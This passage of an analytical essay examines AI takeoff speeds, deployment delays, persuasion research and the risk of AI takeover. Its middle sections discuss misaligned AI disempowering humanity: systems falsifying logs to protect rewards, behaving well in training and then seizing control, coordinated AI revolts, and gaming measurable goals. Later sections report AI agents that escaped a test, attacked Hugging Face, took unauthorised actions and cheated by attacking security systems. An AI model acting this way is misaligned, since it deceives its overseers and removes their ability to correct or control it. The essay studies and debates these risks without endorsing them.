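Davidson's example is about persuading regulators, but regulators' own decisions account for little of the total delay. *An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology* found that cancer drugs spent a median of 75.4 months in clinical development and 6.0 months awaiting approval. An instant decision would have saved about 7% of the combined time.

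AI could save more time by persuading regulators to accept different evidence. *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* (Wong, Mooghali and colleagues, 2023) covers 340 drugs that the FDA approved between 2015 and 2022. Clinical development took a median of 7.2 years for drugs outside the FDA's faster programmes and 4.9 years for drugs with accelerated approval, which lets companies rely on early indicators of benefit. Accelerated approval may not account for the whole difference, because it is reserved for serious conditions, where trials may be quicker for other reasons.

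A trial also can't be shorter than the treatment it tests. Insilico says AI designed its lung disease drug rentosertib, which entered phase III in 2026. City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) reports that the trial will give 320 patients at 47 Chinese sites 52 weeks of treatment each and should run until the end of 2029. AI might shorten the rest of those roughly three years by finding patients sooner, but each patient would still need 52 weeks of treatment.

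A more effective drug could allow a smaller trial. If its effect is twice as large, researchers need only about a quarter as many patients to detect it. But a smaller trial reveals less about rare harms. By the rule used earlier for the claims office, if 300 people take a drug and none has a certain serious side effect, we can be confident only that it affects fewer than about 1% of patients.

Replacing trials with simulations, which can take a month or less, would save the most time. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* describes a start-up, BioinvestGPT, that correctly predicted the results of five out of six trials. Someone guessing by coin toss would do at least that well about one time in nine. The Nobel-winning chemist Michael Levitt says scientists have good computer models of proteins but not of patients. Superhuman AI might build good models of patients, but regulators would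 probably want to check their predictions against real trials before relying on them, and those trials would take years.

Even imperfect simulations could help by screening out drugs that won't work. Only about 12% of drug candidates win approval, so patients often wait through years of trials for a drug that fails. The evidence that AI already improves these odds is mixed. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports that 45% of AI-focused companies' drugs advance from phase II, compared with 29% across the industry. A 2024 analysis cited by City News Service found a rate of 40%, which it reported as no better than usual. Both rates are based on few drugs.

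After approval, a company still has to manufacture the drug and doctors have to prescribe it. A company could build the factory during the trials, but it would waste the money if the drug failed. If AI made success easier to predict, more companies would take that risk, which could shorten the wait after approval even if factories took just as long to build.

### How fast technology and industry could change

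MacAskill and Moorhouse think that once AI can do as much research as all human researchers, it will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years, which they call a *technology explosion*. Medicine may be one of the slower fields.

Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. By one estimate based on trends in early 2025, AI's research effort would grow 25-fold a year, because models become ten times as efficient each year and the computing power for running them grows 2.5-fold. In the estimate's conservative scenario, AI's research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade (5¹⁰).

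Progress would grow much less than effort, because researchers duplicate one another's work and make the easiest discoveries first. MacAskill and Moorhouse represent both effects with a standard formula from economics:

rate of progress = constant × (research effort)^0.75 ÷ (level of technology)^2.4

By this formula, a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow about 600-fold, far less than ten-million-fold.

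But the formula leaves out the time spent waiting for experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could plan experiments extremely well and replace some with simulations, and that fast progress in fields such as mathematics could make up for slow progress elsewhere. That last point is about average progress across fields, so it doesn't help a patient who is waiting for a drug trial.

In a footnote, they try a less favourable formula in which extra researchers become almost useless because the remaining work has to wait for experiments. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then raises productivity growth to 19.6% a year, not far above the 15% they need. That figure doesn't account for discoveries getting harder, and they concede that the case "no longer seems clear".

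They also allow for a lag of a few years before AI's research leads to new technology. Like a constant deployment delay, this lag would postpone the rapid progress without slowing it.

Someone also has to build the new technology. If robots could do nearly all physical work, factories could produce more robots and factories with hardly any human labour, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call an *industrial explosion*. In their simplest example, an automated factory can build another in two years, and three quarters of the factories are doing so at any time. The number of factories then grows 1.75-fold every two years, so it doubles about every two and a half years. They base the two-year build time on the one to three years it takes to build a power plant or high-tech factory, ignoring permits, though Tesla built its Shanghai factory in ten months.

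Even this growth would take a long time to transform the economy if it started small. If automated factories began with 1% of the capacity of today's industry, they would need 6.6 doublings to match it, which would take about 17 years at this rate. Doubling every six months would shorten that to just over three years. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider doubling times of months possible, since a $100,000 robot that works around the clock might pay for itself in under six months.

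Governments could slow deployment by taking years to issue permits. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a single country that waived permits would soon have most of the world's industry, which would pressure other countries to follow. That country would still need enough land, materials and energy, and other countries could refuse to trade with it.

Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* argues that much of the disagreement about AI's dangers stems from different views on how quickly physical technology would advance once AI automates science. People who expect a fast takeoff think AI would need only days to months to invent technologies that would have taken humans centuries. Those who expect a slow takeoff think the world would become unrecognisable within years, because AI would first have to automate the physical production of chips and other equipment. Many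 sceptics expect research to speed up only modestly.

### Persuading people and persuading institutions

Davidson's argument also depends on AI being persuasive, and there is now good evidence that it can be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published June 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a person for about 14 minutes without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

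AI raised agreement by about 13 points more than the control conversation did. The human persuaders raised it less, even though the best could win £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |
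| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI seems to have won by providing more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI's replies to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

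Most of the effect on opinions faded. In follow-ups five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. AI's effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months.

This is weak evidence that AI could persuade an institution. Changing a drug regulator's decision takes more than shifting the average opinion of its staff in a short chat, because several officials have to agree, the law sets the standard of evidence, and opponents can challenge the decision in court with AI of their own. The participants were paid volunteers with little at stake. AI's lead was also smaller among people who knew more about the issue, and regulators know a lot about drugs.

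Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell them apart. An honest AI might therefore lose little persuasive power by sticking to the truth. But a regulator who knows this has good reason not to trust a convincing argument. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that people may become more stubborn in general once AI can argue well for anything. A careful regulator would ask for trial results instead, so the decision would still have to wait for patients to complete 52 weeks of treatment.

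### When people want to go slowly

An aligned AI wouldn't necessarily try to end every delay. If people understood what they were giving up and still wanted to move slowly, an AI that respected their wishes would help them go slowly. Suppose superhuman AI could clear the other obstacles by 2036, but people wanted four more years of testing and public debate before handing over the last decisions. AI would then not do all cognitive tasks until 2040, and impact takeoff would last eight years instead of four.

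Respecting people's wishes about a delay is easiest when they agree. Nobody wants a drug application to sit unread in a queue, so an aligned AI could help clear the backlog. But if doctors want to keep AI from prescribing drugs and patients want to let it, respecting one group's wishes means overriding the other's. An AI aligned with its developer and users might also help a company lawfully and honestly lobby against a delay that most voters support.

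Much would depend on how developers design AI advisers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that an adviser could flatter its users or challenge them, and could help a politician pursue selfish aims or refuse. An AI that only answers questions might leave a delay in place until someone asks about it. One that volunteers advice might tell a health minister how many patients would die during a two-year wait, and she might change her mind. That seems compatible with respecting her decision, provided the AI is as ready to tell her the risks of hurrying. Honest advice could also lengthen a delay, if the AI noticed a danger that a hospital had missed.

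Competition could also end a delay that people chose, if one country went ahead while the others waited. AI might help by negotiating agreements to wait and checking that everyone keeps them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, for example, a temporary ban on sending probes to settle other star systems, so people have time to decide, with AI's advice, how to govern space.

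## Could misaligned superhuman AI bypass deployment decisions altogether?

An aligned AI that could treat more patients would still have to wait for a regulator's permission. A misaligned AI might not wait if it could *disempower* humanity, that is, permanently leave people unable to control what happens. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson therefore expects impact takeoff to be faster than capabilities takeoff if people don't align AI, the reverse of his forecast if they do.

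His argument has four steps:

1. People decide where to use AI, and their caution, regulation and slowness keep its impact well below what it could be.
2. AI improves until misaligned systems, acting together, could disempower humanity.
3. The systems realise this and try.
4. If they succeed, human decisions no longer limit them, and their impact jumps even though they are no more capable than they were the day before.

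*Takeoff speeds report* describes an extreme case in which regulation leaves AI with almost no economic impact until misaligned AI suddenly takes over. Suppose developers build 20%-AI in 2030 and 100%-AI in 2033, as in the earlier examples, and regulators keep both out of the economy. In 2034, a misaligned superhuman AI seizes control and starts doing all cognitive work. The delay is then four years for 20%-AI and one year for 100%-AI, so impact takeoff lasts 3 + (1 − 4) = 0 years.

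A deployment delay of zero years is more realistic for an AI taking control than for an AI increasing production. A misaligned AI could ignore a court order, but it would still need time to build a factory or finish an experiment. World output might even fall after a takeover, so Davidson's growth-based measure of takeoff could miss AI's largest effect.

Human decisions could easily delay AI deployment long enough to make the first step true. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* estimates the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. It gives a 25% chance of less than three years and a 50% chance of less than ten. Davidson expects superhuman AI within about a year of human-level AI, so people might still be doing most knowledge work when it arrives.

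The third step depends on why an AI would want power. Christiano's workshop talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, describes two possibilities. Developers can train a system by letting it act, measuring the results and rewarding the ones they like. A system trained this way to write code might learn to falsify the logs its developers check. In the extreme case, it could best protect its rewards by making sure nobody could ever correct them. Alternatively, training might leave a system with some unrelated goal. It would then behave well during training so that developers didn't change it, and take over once it could. Christiano finds both plausible, but he calls his conclusions speculative and puts the chance of such outcomes in the tens of percent.

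### The chance that dangerous AI comes before large economic effects

In 2023, Davidson estimated a probability of about 15% that dangerous AI would arrive before AI adds $3 trillion a year to world output, and he called the estimate "especially non-robust". The estimate leaves out whatever AI contributes by doing AI research.

For this to happen, AI would have to be doing less than a tenth of the work it was capable of. Davidson expects AI to be able to perform more than 60% of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85%, before it can disempower humanity, whereas $3 trillion a year corresponds to only about 6% of cognitive tasks.

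That wouldn't require an unusually long delay if progress were as fast as Davidson thinks possible. If AI went from being able to do 6% of tasks to 60% in two years, any deployment delay longer than two years would be enough, even if it stayed constant.

Besides the large gap between 6% and 60%, he had other reasons for not going above 15%. Developers train AI to do valuable work and, except perhaps in the military, don't train it to seize power. Organisations rearrange their work to get more out of AI, and he hoped they would also take precautions against a takeover. He also thought human-level AI was unlikely by 2030, when AI might already be adding more than $3 trillion a year.

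AI revenue has grown a lot since Davidson used estimates of $10 billion to $100 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue alone rose from $41 million in 2023 to $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* reports revenue of $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $16.8 billion for those three quarters.

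At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic would earn about $67 billion a year, or one forty-fifth of $3 trillion. If its revenue kept growing by 45% a quarter, as it did between the second and third quarters, it would reach $3 trillion a year in about two and a half years. At the previous quarter's growth rate, it would take about one year. These are extrapolations, not forecasts. Anthropic's revenue would have to equal about 2.5% of world output, which was $118 trillion in 2025, and demand for its products might already be close to saturation, according to Understanding AI.

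Revenue also differs from what AI adds to output. A customer who pays $1,000 for work worth $5,000 gains $4,000 that doesn't appear in Anthropic's accounts. On the other hand, Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. Mint says these probably include rival developers who trained their own models on Claude's answers. Davidson wouldn't count that work towards the $3 trillion, because it is AI research.

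In a broader estimate, the research firm IDC puts AI's total economic impact through 2031 at $22.5 trillion, which Anthropic's prospectus describes as probably too low. If the total covers the six years from 2026, it averages $3.75 trillion a year, which is above Davidson's threshold.

This growth makes it more plausible that AI will be adding $3 trillion a year by about 2030, as Davidson thought it might. The growth doesn't show that his 15% estimate was too high, because that estimate depends on which threshold AI reaches first, and AI's abilities have also advanced quickly.

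### Why world output may give a late warning

Someone who knew when economic growth would speed up might still not know when it would be too late to prevent an AI takeover. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the date to worry about is the *point of no return*, when people who want to reduce AI risk lose most of their ability to do so. He thinks this could happen years before AI visibly rules anything. It could also happen years before a four-year doubling of world output, the event used in Christiano's test for slow takeoff.

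In one of his examples, a developer has an undeployed superhuman AI that nobody knows how to align. Rivals will soon build and deploy their own, and there isn't enough time to convince them of the danger. AI might then need years to conquer the world, but nobody could stop it. World output needn't have changed at all by this point.

His other examples involve weaker AI. AI products might make so much money that their defenders could block any attempt to slow development or keep AI out of positions of power. Or AI might be good at persuasion but little else, and leave the public and governments too divided to take the risk seriously.

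AI could gain power before it raises world output, because gaining power may take less time and money. Raising output means designing products, building factories and competing with established firms. Political and military victories can come sooner. Kokotajlo points out that Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI that costs $1 million a day to run is far too expensive to replace office workers, but a political faction might find it cheap as a secret adviser.

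Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonialism. European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but growth in world output didn't really pick up until around 1850. World output may be the wrong figure, though. Estimates from the Maddison Project, which compiles historical economic data, imply that Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, and 0.39% between 1500 and 1700. Someone watching the conquering countries might therefore have noticed a change much earlier. He accepts that output in the most advanced countries is a better guide. He thinks the share prices of AI companies are better still, though not a great guide either.

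People may also have other warnings before economic growth speeds up. Kokotajlo imagines a world where new AI products take years to spread, so the point of no return passes while growth is still normal. By then everyone is already alarmed, because weaker AI is very profitable, research is visibly accelerating and smaller failures have shown what can go wrong. When the delayed products spread, growth jumps from 3% a year to 300%, with no period of 30% growth in between.

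Gradual economic growth would not guarantee safety either. If a human-level AI cost $10,000 per hour of thought, it might overcome its opponents long before it was cheap enough to transform the economy. Output could then rise so gradually that the takeoff would count as slow by Christiano's test, even though people had already lost control.

### Whether a takeover needs wide deployment first

In Davidson's extreme case, AI takes over while hardly anyone is using it. Christiano thinks a takeover is more likely in a world where AI already runs factories and data centres, writes most code, makes most financial trades and would fight any war. The danger there is that all the most capable systems might have the same fault and turn on people together. A single badly behaved system wouldn't be much of a threat, because other AI systems would stop it or alert people.

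Christiano compares an AI revolt to a coup. Each system has a reason to behave as long as it expects the others to, because they would crush a lone rebel. Once it expects them to rebel, it has a reason to join in. A war could set off a revolt by making it harder for people to notice and correct problems, and each system that rebelled would then encourage others. An earlier revolt, when AI was less widespread, would achieve much less. Christiano thought that if every deep-learning system in use at the time of his talk had turned against humanity, people would probably have been OK.

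Deployment also comes first in the scenario in Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. Many copies of a model called Alex advance technology so quickly that people lose track of what the copies are doing. Until this has gone far enough, Alex has more to gain by mostly giving people what they want than by taking control.

Eliezer Yudkowsky doesn't think an economic boom has to come before an AI takeover. He thinks a capable enough AI could act very quickly, or gather resources without drawing attention, so that its takeover would surprise almost everyone.

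Much of this disagreement is about how far ability can make up for a lack of access. An AI that nobody had connected to a bank or an army would have to earn or steal money, break into computers or persuade people to act for it. It would also need people to keep the power stations running until it had robots that could.

A model that an AI company uses only for its own research may still have access to large amounts of computing power and the company's code, and may help design its successor. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano accepts that broad deployment becomes less likely as takeoff gets faster, and that the same basic problems would then arise inside an AI lab. Davidson's extreme case is therefore most plausible if AI companies use their own models heavily while the rest of the economy hardly uses them.

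### Losing control gradually

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano expects people to lose control more slowly, through ordinary deployment. He argues that AI will be better at reaching goals that are easy to measure than at doing what people really want. For example, a police force might use AI to reduce the number of reported crimes. At first the AI might do this by preventing crime, but eventually it might be easier to suppress complaints and hide the police's failures.

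People could correct such problems for a while by choosing better measures. As AI made the world more complicated, they would also need AI to find the problems, and would understand less of what was happening. Many would be getting richer, so people would disagree about whether anything was wrong. A country that stopped using AI would fall behind economically and militarily.

Reversing deployment also becomes harder as people delegate more work to AI. Christiano told the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) that once 100 billion AI workers exist, almost everyone doing anything in the world will be an AI that doesn't want people to reverse the change. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that current trends and incentives could be enough to make people lose their influence, even without any single transformative advance or openly hostile AI.

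If people lose control this way, they hand it over one decision at a time, and misaligned AI never has to override human decisions. The usual reasons for delay would still apply to those decisions, so impact takeoff could be slower than capabilities takeoff even though AI was misaligned, which is the opposite of what Davidson forecasts.

The process might still end suddenly. Christiano describes a later stage in which AI systems that seek influence have become useful throughout the economy and government. During a war, natural disaster or cyberattack, some of these systems stop behaving as intended, others follow, and people can't recover. In a quieter version, military leaders give an order and the automated forces ignore it.

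A sudden takeover would then add less to AI's economic impact than in Davidson's extreme case. If AI did 3% of cognitive tasks the day before the takeover, 97% would be left for it to start doing, compared with only 20% if it already did 80%. People might lose just as much control in both cases.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, finds that they all assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. This assumption may be wrong if the early losses do visible harm, because voters might demand that governments stop deploying AI before people lose the rest of their influence. Christiano's point about countries falling behind suggests that governments would refuse, but it applies less if the leading countries stop together.

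### Whether limited deployment also limits the danger

In Davidson's extreme case, regulation prevents the economic effects that might have warned people. But keeping AI out of armies, power grids and factories would also leave a misaligned AI with less to seize. Christiano grants that people have a better chance of understanding AI systems if there are fewer of them and more work goes into each deployment.

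Wide deployment would give people more small failures to learn from, such as an AI disabling the server it runs on, but developers could easily waste this evidence. If they train a system not to disable servers, it might learn to behave well, or to misbehave only when nobody can correct it afterwards. Christiano doesn't know which is more likely. He also warns that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one before a disaster.

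Some warnings don't depend on deployment. Christiano thinks that if these problems are real, researchers will probably be able to demonstrate them convincingly in the lab. People would need some imagination to see what a lab result meant outside the lab, and they might not act on it.

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly took actions nobody had authorised. According to Mint, Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that its models have taken "harmful actions that no user or third party directed". These incidents don't show that superhuman AI would try to disempower humanity, because an agent can break rules to finish a task without wanting lasting power. They also don't show whether such an attempt would succeed, since people may be able to stop today's agents but not far more capable ones.

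Whether limited deployment makes people safer overall depends on how much it reduces AI's access compared with how much warning it takes away. The table illustrates this with invented figures.

| Where people use AI | Chance of takeover without any warning | Share of takeovers that warnings prevent | Remaining chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout the economy and inside AI companies | 20% | 50% | 10% |
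| Hardly anywhere | 8% | 25% | 6% |
| Only inside AI companies | 18% | 25% | 13.5% |

In this example, limiting deployment everywhere reduces the risk, even though people get fewer warnings. Keeping AI out of the wider economy while AI companies use it freely increases the risk, because AI keeps most of its access and people lose half the protection that warnings gave them.

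## Does holding AI back make its later impact more sudden?

If AI keeps improving while people can't use it, they may later get several years of progress at once. Partly to avoid such a sudden change, OpenAI has long argued for *iterative deployment*, which means releasing a series of gradually stronger models and using the experience with each to make the next safer.

### The case for early release

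OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argues for a gradual rather than a sudden transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that is generally smarter than people. A gradual transition would give people time to see the benefits and drawbacks for themselves, adapt the economy and pass regulation. They could also work out what they want from AI while the stakes are still fairly low.

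Suppose criminals use a weak model to imitate a bank's customers on the phone, and it fools staff one time in 50. The bank loses some money and changes how it checks callers. If the first model used against it instead fools staff nine times in ten, the bank has to make the same changes while losing far more money.

OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive in a single jump, according to its *How we think about safety and alignment*. Developers who expect a jump can only practise for it by treating weak models with more caution than they seem to need, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so it expects experience with each system to help make the next one safe.

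Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* gives a related reason to value a slow takeoff. Alignment research will probably be most useful on models that resemble dangerous ones but aren't yet dangerous, and a fast takeoff leaves little time to study them.

Early release also stops unused potential, or *overhang*, from building up. An overhang can be finished models that outsiders haven't used, or computing power that developers could train on but don't. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* points out that if one company withholds a model, another may release something similar later. The public then goes from a weak model to a much stronger one without seeing anything in between.

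### OpenAI's position after the 2026 incidents

Sam Altman defended iterative deployment again on 18 November 2026, two days after California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He called it the only known way to make AI safe, because some risks appear only after a product is released, according to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, recalled a debate before the company first let outside developers build on its models, in which some considered withholding its systems until they were finished. Brockman thought it would be far more frightening to switch on a finished system without having tried weaker versions first.

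The attack is weak evidence for *public* release, though. The agents ran on an unreleased model and escaped from a test. Keeping the model from customers didn't prevent the harm, and OpenAI learned about the danger without a public release.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar lesson from limited internal use. A model built for long tasks misbehaved in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew it from staff, turned the failures into new tests, improved the safeguards and then restored limited access. The company sees this as support for iterative deployment, and the episode is a good argument for starting with a few closely watched users. But internal use can't show how criminals would misuse a model or how schools would adapt to it.

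Altman still accepts some harm from releasing AI. In October, he argued that the benefits of AI far outweigh misuse such as scams and hacks (Revell, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*). He excluded catastrophic risks from this argument, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*. Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* reports that he would be willing to slow development even if it cost OpenAI's investors a lot of money.

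An essay OpenAI published around ChatGPT's fourth anniversary in late November proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Developers could relax these limits as they became more confident in their safety methods. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* adds that developers would have to show their safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, the main question would be whether people could still monitor the models.

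These proposals would restrict what developers build as well as what they release. They fit OpenAI's 2023 statement better than they might seem to, because the company said then that it would change its plans if releases did too much to help malicious people, disrupt society or speed up an unsafe race.

### The case for waiting

A delay gives developers time to test a model and protect it. OpenAI held back parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. When OpenAI then tried to trick Astra into helping with forbidden hacking, the model refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, the models could cheat on very hard tasks by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of cases, and Astra never did. Some of this improvement came from training methods that OpenAI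 had been working on since before the delay, so the figures don't show how much the delay itself helped.

Releasing a model also brings in revenue that the developer can spend on training stronger ones, and it puts pressure on rivals to respond. If releasing one model brings the next forward by six months, people get experience earlier but have less time to apply it before the next one arrives. Altman said in November that he didn't know whether Anthropic's approach to development was safe, and that Anthropic didn't really know what OpenAI was doing either. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reports that he wanted more caution because of this race.

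Some harm also lasts after a developer withdraws a model. OpenAI can cut off a customer in minutes, but a criminal who used its model to steal medical records still has the records. If the developer published the model's weights, the criminal still has the model too.

Experience with weak models may not prepare people for strong ones, either. OpenAI itself calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later systems. For example, developers learn little about catching hidden mistakes from a model that can't hide them.

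A company could limit the release of a risky model by giving it only to trusted users or running it in a restricted environment. It could also release only what the model produces, such as the design of a new drug. Patients would then benefit from the model's abilities, but the public would learn less about what the model can do.

### Four policies compared

Suppose developers build 20%-AI in 2030 and 100%-AI in 2034, and organisations put each to use two years after its release. AI then does 20% of cognitive tasks in 2032, which leaves two years of *warning time* between AI having a large visible effect and developers building 100%-AI. The table shows, with illustrative figures, how four policies would change the warning time.

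| Policy | 100%-AI exists | AI does 20% of tasks | AI does all tasks | Impact takeoff (years) | Warning time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2034 | 2032 | 2036 | 4 | 2 |
| Delay public release by a year | 2034 | 2033 | 2037 | 4 | 1 |
| Delay internal use by a year too | 2035 | 2033 | 2038 | 5 | 2 |
| Slow training, so progress takes 50% longer | 2036 | 2032 | 2038 | 6 | 4 |
| Adopt low-risk uses a year sooner | 2034 | 2031 | 2036 | 5 | 3 |

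Delaying only public release doesn't make impact takeoff faster in this example, but it halves the warning time. Developers still reach 100%-AI on the original date, while everyone else waits a year longer to see how 20%-AI affects the economy.

Delaying internal use as well restores the lost year of warning. This assumes that developers take a quarter longer to reach 100%-AI if they use each new system in research a year late, roughly as in the earlier four-step example. Safety researchers would also lose the newest model's help for that year, though a company can reduce this loss by letting them use it first. When OpenAI moved its research to more secure environments in August 2026, it gave priority to safety and alignment work, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Internal safeguards can slow research even after a pause ends, because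 they use computing power. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models added about 20% to the computing power needed to run them.

Slower training gives the most warning time in the table, because people keep using existing models while their successors take longer to arrive. But one company can't gain that time by slowing down alone. If a rival builds 100%-AI in 2034 anyway, warning time is still two years. OpenAI says its September pause set it back against competitors, which is why it used its November essay to ask for standards that all the leading developers would share.

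Adopting low-risk uses sooner adds a year of warning without holding anything back. A health service might quickly approve AI for booking appointments but still require long trials before AI diagnoses patients. But the extra revenue could speed up AI development, and if it brought 100%-AI forward from 2034 to 2033, the added year would disappear. People who have only used AI to book appointments may also be no better prepared for AI that can break into a hospital's computers.

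### What AI can do and what people have seen it do

People can try a new model and learn what it can do long before their employers put it to work. A release delay takes away this early view. As progress speeds up, even a constant delay widens the gap between what the public has seen and what private models can do.

Governments could be just as badly informed, because they have mostly focused on AI that companies release. Stix and colleagues warn that rapid progress inside one company could let it accumulate power unnoticed and eventually disrupt democratic institutions. They recommend that companies tell selected officials what their internal systems can do and how those systems were tested, so officials would know about models the public can't use. They also recommend that companies and governments plan together for emergencies.

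Companies can also announce what their private models have done. In 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim in geometry. But an accountant can learn very little from this about whether the model could do her job. Companies also have no obligation to announce the results that would worry people most.

### When a delay ends suddenly

A constant delay, such as holding every model back for a year, postpones progress without making it arrive more suddenly, but a barrier with a single end date does make it more sudden, because everything developers build in the meantime becomes available on the same day.

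Suppose AI does 10% of cognitive tasks in 2030, when a government bans its use for any others until 2035. By then, AI is able to do 70%. If employers prepared during the ban and need only one more year to adopt it, AI goes from doing 10% of tasks to 70% between 2035 and 2036. If the government instead lifts the ban for another tenth of all tasks each year, the same rise takes six years.

Lifting a ban in a single day can still have gradual effects if some employers aren't ready. If the slowest need eight years, the rise to 70% takes until 2043. An abrupt impact therefore requires both a lot of unused capability and organisations that can use it quickly. *Takeoff speeds report* describes a gradual case where capabilities rise fast but regulations and safety concerns weaken over many decades, so impact takeoff is slow.

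Regulators could lift restrictions one sector at a time, such as by allowing AI in tax offices before courts. Developers can lift them one ability at a time, as OpenAI did with Astra when it released ordinary uses widely but limited advanced hacking to a small group of testers. Both can stop if an early stage goes badly.

A plan to lift restrictions gradually works only while someone can enforce it. If one country drops its restrictions and the others follow within months to stay competitive, a barrier that was supposed to last ten more years ends almost at once. A misaligned AI that took control would also end every restriction together.

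A pause in training can lead to a larger jump afterward if computing power keeps growing in the meantime. If a developer stopped large training runs for two years while its computing power grew 2.2-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI, its next run could use 4.8 times as much (2.2²). On a logarithmic scale, that is about 17% of the four tenfold increases Davidson expects between 20%-AI and 100%-AI (log₁₀ 4.8 ÷ 4). The jump would be larger if researchers also kept improving their algorithms during the pause, and smaller if the pause covered chip production. One commenter on *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* thinks chip production would be easier to restrain than software because it depends on a fragile supply chain that runs through several countries.

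### Is a slow takeoff soon safer than a fast one later?

In 2023, Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds", meaning that AGI would arrive soon but then improve gradually. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the argument for this view, which is that waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely. Its two writers don't fully accept the argument, and they grant that a late, slow takeoff would be better still if developers could be sure of getting one.

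Holding AI back could make its later impact more sudden for two main reasons. First, developers might find it harder to agree to slow down later. In 2023, there were only a few leading companies, all Western, and most took the dangers of AI seriously. They also needed so much computing power that outsiders could tell who was building advanced AI. Second, a larger overhang of computing power might build up through better chips, a sudden rise in investment or a ban on large training runs.

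Coordination does seem harder by late 2026, roughly as the argument predicted. Epoch AI put the best open-weight models only about four months behind the best models overall, and Altman says the leading companies don't know enough about one another's work. But this also weakens the case for hurrying now, since developers have already lost much of the advantage they were supposed to use. Still, several developers signed a voluntary safety agreement that autumn.

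The argument also assumes that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it. Researchers could study very powerful systems directly, and governments, which often regulate only in response to events, would have something to respond to. Whether a pause helps then depends on how much time it costs later:

gain from a pause = (months gained now × value of each) − (months lost later × value of each)

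One commenter guesses that a six-month pause now would mean three fewer months during takeoff, because better chips would let developers make up half of the lost progress. On that guess, the pause is worthwhile unless a month during takeoff is more than twice as valuable as a month now. Another commenter thinks it is ten times as valuable for alignment research, in which case the pause would gain six months and lose the equivalent of 30.

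Davidson's work gives some support to the link between early arrival and slow takeoff, but only if the difficulty of building 100%-AI is held fixed. In that case, a slow takeoff means that 20%-AI arrives early and has years to speed up research, which brings 100%-AI forward. If the difficulty is unknown, the link can reverse, because greater difficulty tends to both delay 100%-AI and slow the takeoff.

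A further objection is that companies can't simply choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. They have more control over when AGI arrives. A company that hurries to build AGI in the hope of a slow takeoff might therefore get a fast one sooner.

One commenter replies to this objection by imagining two possible worlds. In the first, takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, and humanity's chance of survival is 0% if companies hurry and 1% if they don't. In the second, overhangs matter a lot and alignment is merely tricky, and hurrying raises the chance from 5% to 50%. If both worlds are equally likely, the average chance of survival is 25% if companies hurry and 3% if they don't.

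Hurrying has the better average here because of the assumption that extra time would hardly help in the first world. If extra time raised the chance of survival there to 50% instead of 1%, not hurrying would give an average of 27.5% and be the better choice.
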